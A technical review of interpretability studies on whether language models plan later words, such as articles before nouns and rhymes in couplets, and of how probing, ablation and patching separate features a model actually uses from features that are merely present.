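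Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. Suppose a prompt has n tokens and the model later writes a word t at position n + k, where k > 1, so that it writes at least one other token before t. The first condition, forward planning, is that the model has an internal representation of t that causes it to write t. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write a context that "licenses" t, meaning one that t fits. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the word "an" licenses "accountant".

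*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses the same terms slightly differently. It defines forward planning as creating a representation, at an earlier position, that encodes properties of a later word, and backward planning as using that representation to produce the words in between. It calls planning successful if the representation helps cause the later word and the words in between make that word more likely.

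Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turn the idea into a test for individual features of a sparse autoencoder. They first convert a feature's direction into a ranked list of vocabulary items. If a token that the model will write later is near the top, the feature encodes that future token. They then subtract the feature from the hidden state at an earlier position and let the model continue. The feature counts as planning if this does three things:

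- It changes the next token.
- It changes at least one token between the next token and the future one.
- It removes the future token from the output.

They call it improvisation if suppressing the feature has an effect only just before the model writes the future token. They leave a case undecided if the token already appears in the prompt or the intervention produces nonsense.

| Definition | Link to the later word | Link to the words before it |
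|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation of the word causes it | The same representation causes a context that the word fits |
| Maar and colleagues (successful planning) | An earlier representation helps cause the word | The model uses the representation to write words that make the later word more likely |
| Nainani and colleagues | A feature encodes the word, and suppressing the feature removes it | Suppressing the feature changes the next token and at least one more |
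| Decodability alone | A probe can recover the word | None |

Nainani and colleagues' test doesn't check whether the words in between lead to the future word. Suppressing a feature can send the text in another direction, and the future word may then disappear only because it no longer fits. Read literally, the test also excludes "an accountant", because there is no token between "an" and "accountant", although Nainani and colleagues say their criteria work at any distance.

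Other researchers use "planning" more loosely. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) treats the ability to predict later tokens from hidden states as a sign of planning, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use the word for statistical dependence between hidden states and later output. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which studies rhyme, Ma and Rui call a hidden state a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe recovers the coming rhyme much better from it than from states at other positions. They call it a "causally active planning site" if replacing it with a state from a run with a different rhyme redirects the output to that rhyme. Even the stricter term covers only forward planning, since the words before the rhyme need not change.

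### Four test cases

The table applies the definitions to four examples, the first three from Hanna and Ameisen. The entries are based on how we expect a model to work in each case, not on measurements.

| Example | Later word decodable | Forward planning | Backward planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on | Yes | No | No |
| "The capital of Texas" continues with "is Austin" | Yes | Yes | No |
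| "Someone who handles financial records is" continues with "an accountant" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model computes "Valencia is in Spain", but no question asks for the country | Yes | No | No |

In the counting sequence, the probe can compute later numbers from the current one, so it can predict 10 even if the model doesn't represent 10 until it reaches that number.

In the Texas example, the model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would count as backward planning only if the representation also helped produce "is". It probably doesn't, because a model can predict "is" without computing the capital.

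A speculative feature can be useful without being part of a plan. If the story ends with a question about the veterinarian's name, the Spain feature has no effect. If the question is about the country, the feature helps the model answer "Spain", but it doesn't influence the words before the answer, because the user wrote them.

A model can also plan without pre-caching, which is computing features that are useless for the next prediction but help with later ones. At the word "is", a representation of "accountant" helps predict the next token, "an", so training on the next token alone would reward it. Agreement between neighboring words can therefore show that a model plans, but not that it pre-caches.

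### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen tested this kind of agreement with 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 called for "an". They gave Qwen-3 models of several sizes one worked example before each description. All the models chose "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". The share of "an" cases that the models got right rose with size and exceeded 80% in the 14-billion-parameter model.

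To see how the models selected the next word, Hanna and Ameisen built attribution graphs from transcoder features. In a typical graph for the 14B model, features for "accountant" activated features that promote that word, and these activated features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen then searched automatically for planning features like these at the last token of each prompt and tested them in three ways.

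Setting the planning features to zero on prompts that a model had completed correctly lowered the probability of the right article, but only where it was "an". Multiplying the features by five on prompts where a model had chosen wrongly sharply raised the probability of "an" where it was correct, including in the 4B and 8B models. It had almost no effect on prompts that needed "a". Boosting random features didn't help.

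This difference makes sense if a model writes "a" by default and needs information about the coming noun only to write "an" instead. A correct "a" is therefore little evidence of planning.

In the third test, Hanna and Ameisen checked whether the planning features promote "an" directly, which could happen if the direction for "accountant" resembled the one for "an". They repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the planning features now did harm as often as it helped. Most of their influence therefore seems to go through other features, such as those that promote "an".

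These tests measured only the models' choice of article and didn't check the noun that followed. In a separate experiment, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the same kind of features while the models continued simple stories. The models often wrote the planned word, which is evidence of forward planning, but they seldom put "a" or "an" before it. The features seem to influence the article only when the context already calls for one.

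### Other kinds of agreement

A second task used prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which the model should continue with "is 1". The two smallest models failed when the right verb was "is", the 4B model did slightly worse than chance, and models of 8B and larger were always right. Changing the planning features again affected only the rarer form, "is".

The smaller models could do the subtraction. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb, every model gave the correct number, and the smaller ones usually did so even after the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". They may have computed the number only after the verb, or computed it earlier without using it to choose the verb. In either case, giving the right answer doesn't show that a model planned for it.

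Results were weaker in Spanish, where the models had to choose "el" or "la" before a noun. Recall on "la", the less common article in the test, never exceeded 0.6, and changing the planning features had little effect. The models had few planning features on these prompts, and some of those features represented the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 may not be good enough at Spanish.

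Hanna and Ameisen also tried Chinese, which Qwen-3 handles well. Chinese nouns take measure words, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread", and the right one depends on the noun that follows. In ten sentences, they suppressed the planning features for one noun and added those for another. The measure word changed to match the new noun in about 20% to 52% of cases, depending on the model, and larger models generally did better. The direct effect alone was about half as large. The test is small, but a general push toward a rarer form is a less likely explanation here because the models had ten measure words to choose from.

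### Is "an accountant" one stored phrase?

A model might treat "an accountant" as a single phrase that happens to take two tokens. It would then write "an" as the start of that phrase, without working back from the noun to the article. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also plan in "there is 1 dog left", where a stored phrase is much less plausible.

This reply helps because the model has to calculate the number before it can choose the verb. But "there is 1" is also a common sequence, and a model could learn a separate verb for each of the few numbers in the test. Even then, a representation of "1" that caused the model to write both the verb and the number would meet both conditions for planning. The objection is therefore partly to the definition, which does not require a general rule connecting the goal to the words before it.

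In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) tested for such a rule using invented words. They found a direction in the token embeddings of three small models that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from the rest. It depends on sound more than spelling, since it also correctly classified nearly all exceptions, such as "hour" and "university". They then created 500 artificial tokens with embeddings similar to those of real words, and varied only how far each lay along this direction.

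Each model had to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …", with the invented token in place of the noun. As Kim and Lee moved the token toward the vowel end of the direction, the models' preference shifted from "a" to "an". No training text contained these tokens, so the models could not have stored a phrase for them. The shift is therefore strong evidence of a general rule for choosing the article. It is weaker evidence of forward planning, because the noun was already in the prompt and the models didn't have to come up with it.

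In a second experiment, Kim and Lee used Wikipedia text in which the models had correctly predicted both the article and the next word. They trained a linear map from the hidden state before the article to the model's prediction of the word after it. In late layers, the map's top five predictions included the actual word about 90% of the time. They then used the map to find the matching sound direction in the earlier hidden state. Changing the state along this direction switched the article in 84% to 90% of cases at the best layer. They found similar mechanisms in Italian and French.

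However, the article ("a" or "an") shows whether the next word starts with a vowel sound. By the late layers, the model may already have chosen the article, and the map could have learned to predict the word's sound from that choice. Changing the direction would then switch the article directly, even if the model had not predicted the noun. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) raises a related problem for experiments on verse, where an effect just before the output is compatible with improvisation.

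### Changing a planned answer

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters for planning in question answering. They chose pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and wrote questions that suggest one or the other. For each pair, they averaged the hidden states near the end of each noun's questions and subtracted one average from the other. They then multiplied the resulting vector by 1.5 and added it to the hidden state at a single token near the end of a new question.

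Steering toward "whale" in a question about an elephant made the model answer "whale" more often, but still far less often than it did for questions about whales. Steering worked better on neutral questions, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" The articles ("a" or "an") also shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models.

Models with only one billion parameters showed signs of planning here, although Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models always wrote "a". This may be because the test here was more lenient, requiring only a shift in how often a model used each article rather than the correct choice of article. The prompts also contained an example of each article.

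Every pair contrasts a noun that takes "an" with one that takes "a", so the steering vector could contain information about the article itself. If steering changed "an" to "a", the model might then produce "whale" only because it fits "a". Maar and colleagues checked for this kind of effect in a smaller experiment on Gemma 3 27B, using questions like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and an answer that began "Now there".

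When the correct answer was 3, steering toward 1 produced "is" in 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%. On the question about the keys, the figures were 93% and 58%. When Maar and colleagues wrote "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1". So the steering must have affected the number other than through the verb, as we would expect if it changed a planned answer.

Steering in the other direction, when the correct answer was 1, produced the verb "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number to 3. The choices of verb and number seem to have been largely separate here. Maar and colleagues call the overall evidence for planning suggestive, which seems right for a test that used only two answers. The check with "is" might also be less useful for other models, because in Hanna and Ameisen's tests, supplying "is" often led Qwen-3 14B to answer "1" even when that was wrong.

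### Code and verse

Researchers use agreement tasks to look for a plan where the grammar requires one. Nainani and colleagues looked for plans in less constrained text, using Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. They took 60 short programming problems that the model's instruction-tuned version had solved. Their method classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave neither label to the other 36.

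In one problem, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second element. It wrote `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where the "1" selects the second element. Features for "1" were already active when the model was about to write the comma after `marks`. Suppressing them made it close the parenthesis instead, which left the list sorted by the first element. This fits a plan to select the second element, since the model needs the comma only if it is going to add the `key` argument.

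A second example is less convincing. The model had to write a formula for tetrahedral numbers, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and Nainani and colleagues traced its plan for the "2" back to the word "find" in "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". But under causal attention, the hidden state at "find" cannot depend on the words after it, including "tetrahedral", so it could not have indicated which formula was needed. The feature there passed the test without being a plan for this formula, although features at later positions may have been part of one.

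The base model, before instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. Some of its failures seemed to involve plans for the wrong token. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and wrote a wrong formula. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus sign features, it wrote the correct formula. They conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's choice between plans but doesn't create planning.

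Other evidence on instruction tuning is mixed. Maar and colleagues found that steering had stronger effects on neutral questions in instruction-tuned models. Hanna and Ameisen found that the base models they tested were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", while the instruction-tuned models were much better at choosing between "is" and "are". They suggest that the difference depends on what each kind of training contains, since instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics.

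Nainani and colleagues also gave Gemma-2-2B the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which earlier research had used to study planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gemma continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed both parts of the test at any point in the line. Features that promote "habit" mattered only just before the model wrote it, and suppressing them did not change the earlier words. Gemma apparently selected the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. This is a single couplet, and the method can miss a plan if the sparse autoencoder has no feature for it.

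## Does a language model choose its rhyme before writing the line?

The second line of a couplet has to rhyme with the first, so the first line restricts a word that the model will write several tokens later. The model could choose that word at the start of the second line and write toward it, or write the line freely and choose a rhyme at the end. Either method can produce a good couplet, so the text alone doesn't show which one the model used. Gemma-2-2B apparently chose "habit" only when it reached the end of its line about the carrot. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier given the same opening to a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found a different process.

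### "Rabbit" and "habit" at the line break

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, combining features for sound and features for meaning only at the end of the line to produce "rabbit".

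An attribution graph traced the word back to the line break, the token between the two lines. The graph was built from a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each contribute to several later layers. Features active at "it", the end of the first line, activated features for the rhyming sound. These in turn activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break. The candidate features then contributed to features at the end of the second line that promote "rabbit". The "habit" feature was speculative and went unused because the model wrote "rabbit".

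An attribution graph describes a simplified copy of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues also intervened on the model itself. They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", which they had found in another poem. They tried this at one token at a time, and the final word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

The planned word also affected the words before it. In a second graph, for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different transition that led to "habit". This meets both conditions for planning, because the same representation influenced the ending and the words leading up to it.

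In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme with "light" and has different words leading up to "green". One of the published lines for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

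Injecting a word shows what the model does with a plan that researchers supply, but not how often it plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because the transcoder missed some plans or because the model does not always plan. They also describe their case studies as a biased sample, because their tools gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model and the transcoder are proprietary, so other researchers have had to look for the same process in open models.

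### Which position controls the rhyme?

Maar and colleagues ran the broadest test, using the same 23 open models as in their question-answering experiments. They collected 1,050 first lines from ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "night", and steered the models from one family toward another in the same way they had steered between two nouns. They tried steering at the last word of the first line and at the line break, and the model then wrote the second line.

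Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. The exceptions were two of the models weakest at rhyming, the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and appears in models as small as one billion parameters. They base this conclusion on steering at the last word and on a test of the words in between.

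Steering strength is hard to compare across models. Jacopin calculated such vectors for three small models and found that their length ranged from 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. The same multiplier, 1.5 in these experiments, can therefore steer one model much more strongly than another.

Ma and Rui tested separately whether the rhyme is present at the line break and whether the model uses it there. They trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word, which came about eight tokens after the line break on average. As a control, they trained probes on ordinary text. Accuracy fell as the probes predicted further ahead, and at eight tokens they did no better than a baseline based only on token frequency.

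The probes did much better on couplets. In the largest model of each family (Qwen-3 32B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B), the probe at the line break also clearly beat one at the first token of the second line. This advantage grew with size in Gemma 3, from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen-3 and Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters, the advantage was indistinguishable from zero.

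The control shows that a hidden state doesn't normally reveal a word eight tokens ahead, but ordinary text has no first line that restricts the later word, so this doesn't show that the model has chosen a rhyme. A probe could predict "night" from just a copy of "fright" in the hidden state, as it can predict "York" from "New". Ma and Rui acknowledge that attention may bring the rhyme to the line break without the model using it there.

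They therefore turned to activation patching. They paired first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and moved a hidden state from one run to the other. They then counted how often the second line rhymed with the word from the run that supplied the hidden state. They used five pairs and drew 20 samples for each setting. The prompts already contained the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the test measured control only over how the line ended.

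Patching the line break had a clear effect only in Gemma 3 27B, where it redirected 63% of the rhymes at the best layer (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). In this model, patching the last word worked in the early layers. Around layer 30 it stopped working and patching the line break began to work, so control of the rhyme had moved from the last word to the line break. In Qwen-3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patching the last word worked at every layer, and patching the line break had almost no effect.

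Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 seem to make this transfer. To test them, Ma and Rui changed only the last word, recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise unchanged run. This redirected 57% of the rhymes, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state. Doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect. The 90% is a rough estimate because the test used only five pairs of lines.

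Even Gemma 3 27B doesn't depend entirely on the line break. It still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues prevented later positions from attending to either the line break or the last word alone. Rhyming broke down only when they blocked both, so the model can apparently get the rhyme from either position.

A sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 9B is active on words that rhyme with "night". It is active again at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second line, when no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the rhyming words but not especially at the line break, which fits the failure to steer Llama at that position.

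### The line break in small models

Jacopin (2026) reported in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that steering could also change the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, but only from a single position. That position was the last token of the prompt, and the prompts stopped just before the rhyming word. A correction added in July 2026 acknowledges that this was not the line break, so the result is compatible with improvisation.

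Jacopin later repeated the test with prompts that ended at the line break, so that the models had to write the whole line. They usually wrote the injected word immediately. In Gemma 2 2B, it was the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out," starts with the injected word "around" but keeps the original rhyme with "about". In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the injected word usually appeared only at the end of the line.

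These features might have been the wrong ones, since Jacopin chose them for the words they promote and not by tracing a rhyme back to its causes. Another test on Gemma 2 2B avoided this problem by replacing the whole hidden state at the line break, in every layer, with the state from a poem that differed only in the word before the break. The rhyme matched the other poem in 11 of 1,260 lines with the replacement and 4 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The two hidden states differed, so the line break held some information about the previous word, but the model used little or none of it for the rhyme.

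Jacopin argues that these results limit where the Haiku finding applies but don't refute it. They fit Maar and colleagues' finding that only larger Gemma models responded to steering at the line break. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 70B is far larger than Gemma 3 27B and doesn't use the line break in this way.

### Planning or looking back?

Steering at the last word of the first line would change the rhyme even in a model that never plans. Suppose the first line is "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". The model writes most of the second line before selecting its last word, then attends back to "brick" and selects "trick" because it rhymes. If researchers have made the hidden state at "brick" resemble that of "pain", attention will retrieve a different sound and the model may select "rain". Replacing "brick" with "pain" in the prompt would have the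 same effect, and that wouldn't be evidence of planning either.

Hanna and Ameisen found this kind of looking back in Qwen-3 models. They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics, and the larger models rhymed with more than half of them. They built attribution graphs for the rhyming words in up to 100 successful couplets per model. The larger models showed little sign of planning at the start of the second line. Near its end, features that detect the approaching end of a line became active. These features directed attention to the end of the first line and brought features for its sound into the second.

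Several interventions support this account. When the researchers reversed the near-end features, every model except the smallest rhymed fewer than 20% of the couplets it had originally rhymed. Amplifying the features early in the line made the models rhyme more than two tokens too soon and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Redirecting just five attention heads away from the end of the first line also reduced rhyming substantially, so the models still needed information from the first line while writing the second.

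But a model can look back and also plan. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the position before the rhyme also draws on the line break, where "rabbit" is already active. A model has chosen its rhyme in advance if the line break represents a particular word that has already influenced the line, rather than only a sound that leaves many words possible.

The evidence for Gemma 3 27B mainly suggests that the model carries forward a rhyme sound rather than a chosen word. Ma and Rui could reproduce most of the effect with attention heads that read the last word, while patching the outputs of feed-forward blocks at the line break had no effect. If the model were choosing a word there, we might expect those blocks to contribute. The line break may instead hold a second copy of the rhyme that later positions can attend to.

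Maar and colleagues also tried to steer between two words with the same rhyme, "night" and "light". This changed the probability of a given word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, less than steering between rhyme families did. The larger model may represent a particular word to some extent. But the steering vectors came from only a handful of prompts, so the test may underestimate both models.

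### What the words before the rhyme can show

If a model has chosen its rhyme word in advance, the earlier words in the line should help set up that word. The studies measured this in different ways, which partly explains why they disagree.

The simplest measure is whether the words before the rhyme change at all. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme and amplified those for another. In the 8B and 14B models, the resulting lines departed from the originals sooner than lines that differed only through random sampling. This shows that the rhyme features affect more than the final word, but not that the changed words lead into the new rhyme any better.

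Hanna and Ameisen tested more directly whether models prepare for a rhyme. Steering switched the 8B and 14B models to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, a fair success rate given that even the 14B model rhymed only about 60% of the time without steering. The researchers then removed the last word from both the steered and the original lines and had the steered model complete each one. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases. If the steered lines had been written to lead up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced it more often when completing them.

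When the researchers turned off the steering and had the models finish the lines begun under it, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The words written under steering evidently did not force the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that there was no strong backward planning, although the larger models showed slight signs of it.

Maar and colleagues also removed the first line. For example, they gave a model "And stood for years, enduring every" and checked whether it would complete the line with a word that rhymes with "brick". All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. For lines written under steering, the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the original rhyme for unsteered lines. So the earlier words in the second line seem to make the rhyme more likely, whether it is the original rhyme or the new one.

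These findings are compatible because the tests differ in sensitivity. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the first line is still there and the steering still promotes the new rhyme, so the model can find the rhyme by looking back. This could hide a small contribution from the words in between. When the first line is removed, the model can get the rhyme only from those words, so even a small contribution can be detectable.

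The test without the first line can also make a shared topic look like planning. In one couplet, the first line ends with "a bird's wing" and the second with "sing". A line about a bird may well end in "sing" even if the model never planned the rhyme. Steered lines are better evidence, because the first line stays the same while the target rhyme changes. But a steering vector can also carry some topic, since first lines that end in "night" or "light" are probably about darkness more often than lines that end in "brick".

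The test also doesn't show how early the preparation begins. Maar and colleagues looked closely at four couplets in Gemma 2 9B and found two attention heads that accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affected the output only near the end of the second line. In the couplet about the house, the steered and unsteered versions were the same through "And stood for years, enduring", then one continued with "sun and rain" and the other with "every trick".

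The model may therefore look back shortly before the end of the line, choose a rhyme, and write a short phrase that leads to it. This could count as backward planning, since "sun and" prepares for "rain", but it covers two words rather than a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen found similar features in a small minority of couplets, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they used such features to steer ordinary stories, only about 10% of the outputs, even from the 14B model, contained the target word, made sense and had a phrase adapted to that word, such as "had a recurring dream".

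The Haiku experiments come closest to showing that a particular planned word shapes the line. Both a graph and an intervention connect "rabbit" to an earlier word, "like", but "like" comes only three words before "rabbit". The lines with injected words suggest that a plan can affect words further ahead of the rhyme, since some differ from the originals starting at the first word, but the researchers supplied those plans.

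The table summarizes the results. For the Qwen-3 models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, the percentages are Ma and Rui's redirect rates when they patched all layers at once. A dash means there is no comparable result.

| Model | Rhyme decodable at the line break | Changing the last word redirects the rhyme | Changing the line break redirects the rhyme | Signs of backward planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
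| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for candidate words, in about half of poems | No effect from word features; sound not tested | Yes, 70% of lines end with the injected word | Yes, traced in one couplet |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | Yes, 85% | Yes, 67% | Words favor the rhyme more than chance |
| Gemma 2 9B | A feature for one rhyme family | Yes | Yes, slightly less | Mostly in the final phrase |
| Qwen-3 32B | Yes | Yes, 76% | No, 1% | Words favor the rhyme more than chance |
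| Qwen-3 14B | — | Yes, 63% | Little, 7% | Mixed: above chance in one test, no clear preparation in the other |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | Yes, 75% | No, 2% | — |
| Gemma 2 2B | Some information about the previous word | — | No, 0.9% against 0.3% without patching | None found in the carrot couplet |

The claim that planning is universal therefore depends on counting as planning any early representation of the rhyme that affects the ending and some of the words before it. If planning means choosing a particular word before starting the line, there is good evidence of it only in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and not in every poem. The difference between models may partly reflect the tools, because nobody has applied a transcoder as large as Haiku's to Gemma 3 27B, the open model most likely to have similar features. It is also untested whether Haiku would still write "rabbit" if the sound at the end of the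 first line were changed after the model had formed its candidates. If it did, it would be following a word it had already chosen rather than looking back for a rhyme.

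## How can one tell a feature in use from one that is only present?

In Qwen-3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, a probe can recover the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break, but replacing that state hardly changes the rhyme. The information is present, but the models apparently don't use it at that position. Whether a feature is in use is harder to test when the feature is speculative, because it may do nothing in one text and be essential in another.

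*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) matches types of evidence to the claims they can support, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If a hidden state predicts refusal, refusal is decodable from it. If changing the hidden state makes the model refuse, the change causes refusal under the tested conditions, but the model may normally refuse for other reasons. An average effect over many prompts doesn't establish whether the same change would have stopped the model from answering one particular prompt.

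The table lists the main tests, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a positive result supports | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The property is decodable | The probe may have learned the property itself |
| Probe compared with a control task | The hidden state makes the property easy to read | The model may never use it |
| Ablation in one text | The model uses the feature in that text | Other continuations, backup components |
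| Ablation over many continuations | How much the model uses the feature on average | Rare continuations, backup components |
| Patching or steering toward a chosen value | The feature controls a specific part of the output | Pathways that are idle in normal runs |

### Probes and their controls

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to show how much of a probe's success is memorization. They trained probes on the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, to recover each word's part of speech and, as a control, a random tag assigned to each word.

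A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, so the network's high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

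Even a selective probe can find information that the model does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe recovered tense from one network trained on this data with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was 82.9% for the same kind of network trained on mixed tenses.

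Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been learned in earlier training on other text. When the same kind of network started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82% to 61%. A probe can therefore detect information that was useful in earlier training. In an artificial task, networks even encoded a property that varied at random and had nothing to do with the right answer.

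### Decodable without effect, and the reverse

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches between decodability and causality, in both directions, in a vision transformer, a model that divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. They fine-tuned it to count up to ten objects in simple images. The model's answer comes from an extra token, CLS, which collects information from the patches.

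Researchers trained linear probes to recover the number of objects in an image from different tokens. They also patched hidden states between images with different numbers of objects. For example, they took one object's hidden state from an image with two objects and inserted it at the same object in an image where that object appeared alone.

| Token | Layers | Count decodable | Patching changes the answer |
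|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Weakly | Yes |
| Object | Final | Yes, above 90% | No |
| CLS | Middle | Yes, about 90% | No |
| CLS | Final | Yes | Yes |

In the middle layers, this swap could change the answer from one to two, although the image still contained one object. The information there seems rough, because inserting a state from an image with three objects raised the answer to two but never to three.

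Huang and Chang suggest that attention has stopped carrying information from the object tokens to CLS by the final layers. Similarly, in the sine task, the value sin(10·x) remained in the hidden state when no layers were left to use it. In the middle layers, patching CLS may fail to change the answer for a different reason: later layers may still be writing the count into CLS from the object tokens, which would undo the swap. So a failed patch doesn't show that the information is useless. Huang and Chang checked 20 pairs of images in a single model and call their explanation preliminary.

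### Use in continuations that nobody has written

Ablation, and therefore the ratio Q, can detect a feature's use only at the positions and in the continuation that researchers check. A better measure for speculative features would average over possible continuations of the text.

Suppose researchers remove a feature at position i. Let D(i) be the resulting divergence in the next-token prediction, measured as for Q, and let D(j, c) be the same quantity at a later position j in continuation c. This gives three measures:

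next-token use = D(i)

use in continuation c = D(i) + D(i+1, c) + … + D(n, c)

expected use = the sum over all continuations c of p(c) · [use in continuation c],

where p(c) is the probability of continuation c.

The table shows these measures for the story set in Valencia, using invented numbers. A question about the character's name (probability 0.6), the city (0.3) or the country (0.1) follows the story. In this particular text, the question is about the name. For simplicity, the features affect only the comma after "Valencia" and the answer.

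| | Opening phrase is complete | Token names a city | Valencia is in Spain | Valencia is on the coast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect at the comma | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect at the answer: name | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect at the answer: city | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect at the answer: country | 0 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0 |
| **Next-token use** | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Use in this text** | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
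| **Expected use** | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0 |

The Spain feature scores zero on the first two measures, but its expected use is 0.1 × 2.00 = 0.20, half that of the feature that predicts the comma. An ablation in this text alone could not distinguish it from the coast feature, which scores zero on all three measures only because none of the three questions is about beaches or ports.

If the model writes the continuations itself, expected use equals the divergence between the model's probabilities for whole continuations with and without the feature. If a user writes the question, researchers must decide which questions to include and how likely each one is. Users of a geography tutor, for example, would ask for the country more often than most readers of a story would.

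Random sampling can easily miss rare uses. If a feature matters in 1% of continuations, 100 random samples will miss all of them about 37% of the time. Researchers could instead write questions that require the feature and weight each result by the question's probability. These tests are useful because training can produce features that are rarely needed, like the sine that went unused nine times out of ten.

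### Backup components

Ablation can also miss a feature that is in use, because other parts of the model compensate for its removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages the network to develop backups.

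Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation when they removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts, and it sometimes exceeded the removed head's original effect. Some of it came from the step that rescales the final hidden state, and some from small groups of neurons.

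The best-studied backups are in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads normally copy the name, and researchers have documented eight others that can take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether ablation could find these eight among the other heads. Removing one head at a time separated them from the rest with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measuring each head's effect after removing the three main heads raised the score to 0.94.

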